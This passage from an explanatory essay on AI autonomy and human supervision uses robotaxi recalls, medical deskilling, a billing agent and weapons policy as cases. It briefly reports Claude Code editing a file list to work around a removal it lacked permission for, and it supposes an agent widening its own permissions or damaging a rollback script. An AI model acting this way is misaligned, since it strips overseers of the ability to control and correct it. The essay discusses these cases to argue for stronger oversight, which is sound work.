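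Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors at a hospital whose AI breaks down might at first perform worse than they did before the hospital bought it.

Regular practice may not be enough to prevent loss of skill. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, but their detection rate in those procedures still fell. Doctors in both countries also kept performing the procedure themselves. A programmer who sees only a few escalations gets much less practice and could plausibly lose more skill.

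The Polish results also show why an organisation should measure its staff's performance before the handover. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced. In the second period, they found them in 25.3 percent when they used AI and 22.4 percent when they didn't, so AI seemed to help only in comparison with the later unassisted rate. An organisation that first measures its staff after they have grown used to a system may set the human benchmark too low.

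### Advising a car and driving it

Some people stay involved after a handover. Driverless taxi companies, for example, employ remote staff who help when a car gets stuck. *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* (Brown, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars request help in confusing situations, such as roadworks with unclear signs. A remote worker looks at the car's live sensor data and might tell it to go through slowly in the right-hand lane. The car then steers and brakes itself, using its own sensors.

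A remote driver controls the steering and brakes directly, so any delay in the connection matters much more. If the video is half a second late, a car travelling at 25 mph is more than five metres closer to a pedestrian than it appears to the driver. Remote advice can arrive a few seconds late without much harm, because the car is still detecting pedestrians itself.

Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive its robotaxis. The blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) examines the crash reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Of 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, it counts five in which a remote operator was driving. Three of the five happened after Tesla began removing its in-car monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator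 took over. The post found no crashes with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

This is one blogger's reading of the reports. In two of the five crashes, Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the written description, so a count based only on the field for the driver or operator would miss them. The comparison also covers only crashes, so it can't show how often each company's staff drive a car without crashing.

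Motorhead doesn't think these crashes disqualify Tesla's cars from Level 4. By Wendling's test, a car that needs someone to steer it past an obstacle is Level 3. One could reply that a car has met Level 4's requirement once it stops safely, and that the operator is then moving a parked car. Either way, Tesla's service depended on people who could drive the cars.

It is also important to know how many cars each remote worker covers and how often the cars request help. Suppose 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help every five hours. That comes to 200 requests an hour, which would keep about seven people busy. But cars with the same software tend to get stuck in the same places. If a road closure stops 100 of them at once, ten workers will need 20 minutes to help them all.

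A company therefore needs enough staff to handle its worst hour. Rules that the California DMV adopted in April require a company to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The rules also set qualifications and training for remote staff.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

Remote staff can help a car only if it sends a request or somebody notices a problem. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones, in some cases because they had not recognised the zones.

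NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 vehicles, gives Waymo's account of why it twice restricted freeway driving. The first cases listed were in Phoenix in April, when cars passed ramp closure signs six times. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo explained that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

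Waymo updated the software in June so that cars would recognise these zones better and slow down when they might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. According to the recall report, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July, perhaps because Waymo brought the service back gradually.

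The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

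On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had continued despite the earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo then paused freeway rides in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The cars continued to run on city streets, where they provide over half a million trips a week. Freeway testing was due to continue with trained specialists (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

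On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers reports cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and it kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix. The other concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

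### Stepping down by domain

Waymo went back to human supervision on freeways and kept its driverless service in cities. It had done something similar in the spring, when it recalled cars that might drive onto flooded roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy.

Stepping down in only part of the domain makes caution less disruptive. If managers and regulators could only stop half a million trips a week, they would probably wait for stronger evidence of danger. A freeway ban mostly makes journeys longer, so they can impose one on weaker evidence.

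A partial step down works only if the problem stays within the part the company has closed. A car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway, so the ban is easy to enforce. But police can direct traffic at almost any junction, so no boundary on a map would remove that problem. A car that fails to recognise a closed freeway lane may also misread a closed city street. Waymo's cars had a good record in cities, where traffic is slower, but the company still needs to check whether the two problems have the same cause.

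California treated the robotaxi company Cruise differently in 2023. That October in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Within weeks, the DMV suspended both permits that let Cruise operate without safety drivers. It concluded that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and its owner, General Motors, ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

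Banning Cruise's cars from certain roads would not have solved the problem, because the car made things worse while trying to reach a safe state, and a collision that triggers such a manoeuvre could happen on almost any street. The DMV also could not confidently design a narrower restriction if it did not trust the company's information. California's 2026 rules explicitly allow limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, but regulators can use these limits well only if the company honestly reports what went wrong.

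### Why complaints come too late

Many organisations would naturally wait for a certain number of complaints or incidents before reducing a system's autonomy. By then, the system has usually been making more errors for some time.

Suppose the billing agent makes 20 fixes a night. At the rates in its safety case, the tests stop a faulty fix about once every three nights, and one fix every 50 nights leads to wrong invoices for customers. After a model update, the share of faulty fixes rises from 2 to 20 percent. Nothing else changes, so the tests now stop about three faulty fixes a night, and one fix every five nights leads to wrong invoices.

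If half of these fixes eventually bring a complaint, 30 days later, the company will receive its third complaint after an average of 60 days. It could instead step down as soon as the tests stop three fixes in one night:

| | After three complaints | After the tests stop three fixes in one night |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before stepping down | 60 days | Less than 2 nights |
| Fixes that have led to wrong invoices by then | About 12 | Probably none |

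Waiting for the first complaint before stepping down would still take an average of 40 days. That estimate is also optimistic, because undercharged customers rarely complain. The test threshold would cause a false alarm about once every eight months, which seems acceptable in exchange for stepping down almost two months sooner.

The number of fixes stopped by the tests can fall because the tests have got worse, which makes the agent seem to have improved. The company can guard against this by planting ten faults a week and counting how many the tests catch. Tests that normally catch 80 percent of faults will catch four or fewer of the ten in less than 1 percent of weeks, but if their catch rate has fallen to 20 percent, this will happen in about 97 percent of weeks.

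Incident counts have the same problem as complaints. For a driverless car, earlier warnings might include braking late near traffic cones or needing remote help at a road closure. California's new reporting rules require companies to report hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck. These events are more common than crashes, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. They need interpretation, though, since a car may have braked hard to avoid hitting a child.

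### Rules for stepping down

The company should write its thresholds down before it removes the supervisor. After an incident, the people who run the system can nearly always find a reason to treat it as a special case. For the billing agent, the rules might look like this:

| Signal | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty fixes stopped by the tests | 3 in one night | A programmer approves every fix before it goes live |
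| Planted faults caught by the tests | 4 or fewer out of 10 in a week | A programmer approves every fix before it goes live |
| Wrong invoice found in a random sample | 1 | A programmer approves every fix of that type |
| Merge outside the agent's domain | 1 | The agent loses permission to merge anything |
| Confirmed complaint about a wrong invoice | 1 | A programmer approves every fix of that type and checks the past month's |

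Complaints still belong in the table because customers may notice an error that every check has missed, but they should not be the main signal.

The trigger for stepping down should be outside the system it controls. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone can't respond to it by slowing down or requesting help. For the billing agent, a separate program should count the signals and withdraw permissions. The agent must not be able to edit that program or its data. A named person outside the product team should also be able to order a step down without asking the team first.

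In April and May, Waymo's own committee restricted freeway driving soon after incidents. In the autumn, freeway rides continued through eight incidents, and the nationwide pause came only after California had acted. The company may have taken other measures in those weeks. Even so, a published limit on construction-zone entries would have let outsiders see whether the company was following its own rules.

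Stepping down also requires people who can do the work. If reviewing a fix takes 15 minutes, one programmer can review 20 a day in five hours. If writing a fix by hand takes two hours, replacing the agent would take 40 hours of work a day, or five programmers. The company can therefore return to approvals quickly but may not have enough programmers to go back to manual work, so it should decide beforehand which fixes can wait.

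Programmers should also practice for a return to approvals. Each month, they could write a few fixes without the agent and review some that contain planted errors. The company can then compare their speed and the share of errors they catch with the figures from before the handover. If that share has fallen from 50 to 20 percent, returning to approvals will provide much less protection than the plan assumes, and the company may need to add a second check or reduce the number of fixes.

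Finally, the plan should set conditions for returning to the higher level, and these should require more than installing a software update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 because some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked, because most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

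California's conditions for Waymo are better. The company has to provide evidence that its cars can detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their domain and respond to them safely. The DMV then decides whether freeway driving may resume.

That evidence should include the number of difficult situations a car has met, since a month without an incident means little if the car met few closures. Whichever date is right for the summer return, Waymo's cars had been back on freeways for at least about two months before the first incident that Rivers lists. If cars pass 300 representative closures without an error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on their failure rate. Engineers also need to count the errors that specialists in the test cars prevent.

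The return should also happen in stages, perhaps starting with one stretch of freeway where Waymo receives reliable notice of closures. If the same kind of error recurs after a fix, as it did on Waymo's freeways, the next return should require more evidence than the last.

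## Deciding which decisions should keep a human supervisor

People may still want a person to make a decision even when an AI system has passed every test and regained its permissions after an incident. They may expect the system to make mistakes that only a person would catch, or want somebody to answer for the result. They may also believe that some decisions belong to people, however well a machine makes them.

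### Three reasons for keeping a person

Anthropic's testers stopped about 14 percent of dangerous commands, while its automatic check stopped 89 percent. If a human supervisor is there only to catch errors, the automatic check is the better choice. But catch rates can't settle who should be responsible for a deleted database, or whether a machine should be making the decision at all.

Responsibility requires someone whom others can question, sue or dismiss, but that person doesn't have to approve every action. A restaurant owner, for example, is responsible for meals she never tasted. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) treats accountability as a separate need, which good oversight can support but doesn't guarantee.

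The moral claim is that a machine should not make certain decisions even if it would make them well. Many people would want a judge to decide whether someone goes to prison even if software gave more consistent sentences, because they think a defendant deserves a hearing from someone who can understand their reasons. Similarly, Digital Watch's *Humanists UK urges government to adopt human-centred AI principles* describes a declaration that AI should support human judgement. But if the software would convict fewer innocent people, keeping the judge means sending more of them to prison. The moral claim therefore seems strongest when a decision deliberately imposes something serious on someone who has not agreed to it. It is weak when the person affected would prefer whichever option makes fewer mistakes.

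We can find out why people want a human supervisor for a particular decision by imagining an automatic check that catches every error. If nobody would then want the supervisor, the supervisor was there to catch errors. If people would object to removing the supervisor even if a named manager also accepted full responsibility for whatever the system does, their objection is moral.

### The argument against full autonomy

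*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as they give up more control. Its scale has five levels. The lowest is a model whose output doesn't affect what the program does next, and the highest is an agent that writes and runs new code. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around such limits.

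Mitchell and colleagues considered how rising autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some effects are mixed. For example, more autonomous agents may save people more time, but they also create more errors to fix. Safety and security get worse, and the researchers found no clear benefit in full autonomy. They drew on research, product descriptions and news articles and didn't count accidents, so they could explain how harm could grow with autonomy but not how fast.

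Mitchell and colleagues also give little weight to the errors people make when they are in control. Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so giving up control can reduce risk if the replacement is good enough. Their paper ends with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The example is a good argument for independent evidence, but someone who saw only the faulty display might well have believed it.

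Which agents count as "fully autonomous" depends on whether one uses the paper's table or its text. The table puts any agent that creates and runs new code at this top level, which would include the overnight coding agent. The text also requires the agent to do this "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent that can work only in a separate copy of the code.

The narrower definition supports requiring human approval for any change that could weaken people's ability to step in later, a rule that is hard to dispute. If the billing agent writes a bad discount rule, the company can restore the old one, but if the agent damages the rollback script or widens its own permissions, the company may be unable to correct that mistake or the next one. Even a very good automatic check offers little reassurance here, because one missed change could disable the other checks.

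### Human control as a principle

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control over AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he was worried about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The first of its four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

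This guardrail requires less than the principle seems to. People can notice a fault and step in without supervising each car, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. If control meant that a person had to approve or watch every action, all driverless taxis would break the rule. The guardrail doesn't specify how quickly or reliably people must notice faults. Unless the final agreement does, governments could describe almost any existing arrangement as human control.

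Microsoft has proposed a similar principle for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to guide development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

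Such a ranking could prevent workarounds like the one in Ji and colleagues' test, where Claude Code edited a list of files that it couldn't remove in the usual way. Under Microsoft's draft, an agent without permission to remove the files should stop and report that it couldn't finish. Developers would still have to give the agent a safe state to stop in and test whether it follows the code.

### Objections to approving every action

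Anthropic expects that requiring people to approve every action would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and would prefer that regulators ask whether people can intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents, which are more convenient when they need fewer approvals, but its results with human testers support the argument.

Human approval might work better if it were required only for irreversible actions. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, a person would get about 8 requests per 1,000 actions, few enough to read properly. The figure is rough, because Claude classified the actions and often couldn't see the wider system around them. The rule would also miss actions that can be undone but do serious harm first, such as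 switching off a hospital's records for an afternoon.

Anthropic's alternative is for people to be "in a position to intervene", but they can intervene only in problems they notice, so the standard could mean as little as clicking through prompts. Regulators who adopt it should ask for evidence, such as the share of planted errors that supervisors stop in time. The case against approvals is also weaker in law, medicine and finance, where people can't check an agent's work just by running it.

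Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider the institutions around these decisions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform, and they criticise people who treat existing procedures as fixed, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

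They apply the same reasoning to medicine. If AI speeds up drug discovery, slow clinical trials may still delay new treatments, so they want researchers to find out whether trials can be made faster. A clinic should likewise work out what a doctor's signature on a repeat prescription achieves, then see whether something else could achieve it with less delay.

This is a reason to replace some approvals and to keep them until the replacement exists. Organisations may take years to settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes, but a user can turn off its approval prompts in seconds. People may therefore remove human supervision quickly even if institutions change slowly.

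### Overseeing a system and controlling it

People often use "oversight" and "control" to mean the same thing. Manheim and Homewood separate them mainly by timing and purpose. Control operates before or during an action and aims to prevent failures. Oversight usually comes afterwards, or takes place at the level of policy, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage or discourage a repeat. They also describe active oversight, in which a person watches the system and can use a control to stop it. For the billing agent, the difference looks like this:

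| Arrangement | Type | What it can do about a bad discount rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions block merges outside the discount code | Control without a person | Nothing, because the agent may edit discounts |
| A programmer approves each merge | Control by a person | Stop it, if the programmer recognises the fault |
| A programmer watches and can pause the agent | Active oversight | Stop it, if the programmer notices in time |
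| A programmer reviews merges the next day | Oversight afterwards | Undo it, perhaps after some customers have overpaid |
| A manager reads monthly incident reports | Oversight of policy | Make a repeat less likely |

Speed and reversibility determine which of these is enough. Manheim and Homewood note that banks catch some fraud only after a payment, but in time to reverse it. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance. If an action can kill someone, oversight afterwards can't prevent that death. Reading accident reports could satisfy a law that required only oversight in this narrow sense, but the EU AI Act requires more, including the ability to stop the system.

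Using a system in a new way can also remove control, even if the software stays the same. In one of Manheim and Homewood's examples, a self-driving car relies on someone inside being able to take over if rain blocks its sensors. That arrangement fails if the car starts carrying unaccompanied children.

### When a supervisor only absorbs blame

Some organisations include a person in a process only "to check a box", as Manheim and Homewood put it. The person approves decisions, but the system isn't designed to let them use their own judgement. They catch few errors, even though their name is on every decision.

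Suppose a clinic has a doctor approve 400 AI-recommended prescription renewals in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the doctor can properly check at most 96. If one of the other 304 harms a patient, the record will show the doctor's approval, but the clinic's managers set the workload and should answer for the harm.

It is fair to hold a supervisor responsible for missing an error only if they had enough information and time to recognise it, and could refuse without being punished for slowing things down. Planted errors help show whether this was realistic. A company that kept relying on its reviewers after learning that they did no better than Anthropic's tired testers could hardly blame one of them for a miss. Someone must still be accountable, and catch rates help identify who that should be.

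Manheim and Homewood recommend documenting each method of supervision, including the risks it covers, what the person does, the conditions it depends on and how it could fail. For the clinic, an adequate entry would include conditions that an inspector could check, such as "a doctor has five minutes and access to the patient's full record", and not just "a doctor approves every renewal".

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

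The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers of such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That wording doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then let the weapon select individual targets. The directive also doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense.

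Human Rights Watch (2023) considers human judgement essential for complying with international humanitarian law, and criticises the revision for failing to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. Defenders of the phrase could reply that the appropriate level differs between a ship under missile attack and a drone above a town. That is a good reason to have more than one standard, but the military could still write down what each situation requires.

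The directive's reasons mostly concern errors and responsibility. The US Department of War says the aim is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care. Neither the aim nor the requirement depends on the moral claim that a machine should never decide to kill.

The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover an agent that attacked a power station's computers, even if the attack killed people. Just Security described an update to the directive as pending in mid-2026 and called for tighter definitions, because people confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether a newer version has replaced it.

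### A code change, a prescription and a use of force

The three reasons for keeping a person have different weight in different decisions:

| | Billing code change | Prescription renewal | Attack on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Automatic checks can take over once tests support it | Depends on the drug and the measured miss rates | A person helps if they have time and independent evidence |
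| Responsibility | A named manager | The company or clinic, and any doctor with a real chance to review | The commander who authorises the attack |
| Moral claim | Usually weak | Weak if the patient agrees | Strong |

Manheim and Homewood think that people can't meaningfully oversee an AI's changes to complex software in real time, because even the developers often don't understand the effects. Their view is too pessimistic for a ten-line discount fix, but testing the fix on last month's orders will probably still reveal more than reading it. The company can therefore stop requiring human approval for such fixes once it has enough evidence, provided a manager is accountable for the results.

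Some code changes also involve a decision about how to treat people. If an agent rewrites the rule for cutting off customers who pay late, tests can confirm that the code follows the new rule, but not that the rule is fair. A manager should therefore decide on the rule, even if nobody needs to read the code.

The moral case for requiring a doctor's approval is weak when an adult wants to renew their usual hay fever tablet. They have agreed to the treatment and would presumably choose whichever arrangement makes fewer mistakes. They may still want to be able to talk to a doctor, but that doesn't require a doctor to approve every renewal. It is less clear whether doctors are needed to catch errors, because Utah has not measured how many unsafe renewals its reviewers stop. Until someone does, a doctor should keep approving renewals of riskier drugs such as blood thinners.

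A doctor, however, should make any decision to refuse a renewal, because refusal can impose a serious loss on patients against their wishes, such as the loss of their epilepsy medicine. Utah's system fits this principle because it can renew a prescription or escalate the case but cannot refuse treatment by itself.

An attack on people can't be undone, and no test fully reproduces a war. A person can catch errors if they have a separate source of information, as the Americans did in 1980. An operator who sees only the weapon's own label for a target and has ten seconds to object will mostly take the blame for errors rather than catch them.

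The moral case for keeping a human supervisor is also strongest for decisions to kill. The people who may die have not consented, and many would say that only someone who understands what killing means and can refuse to do it should make that decision. The main objection is that if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians, more civilians would die if a human had to decide.

A military could answer much of this objection by requiring a person to authorise every attack and allowing the machine only to cancel attacks, for instance when civilians come into view. Waiting for authorisation would be too slow against an incoming missile, which may leave a ship's crew only seconds to respond. But shooting down a missile doesn't kill anyone directly, so the moral objection is much weaker, and the commander can decide beforehand when to switch the defence on.
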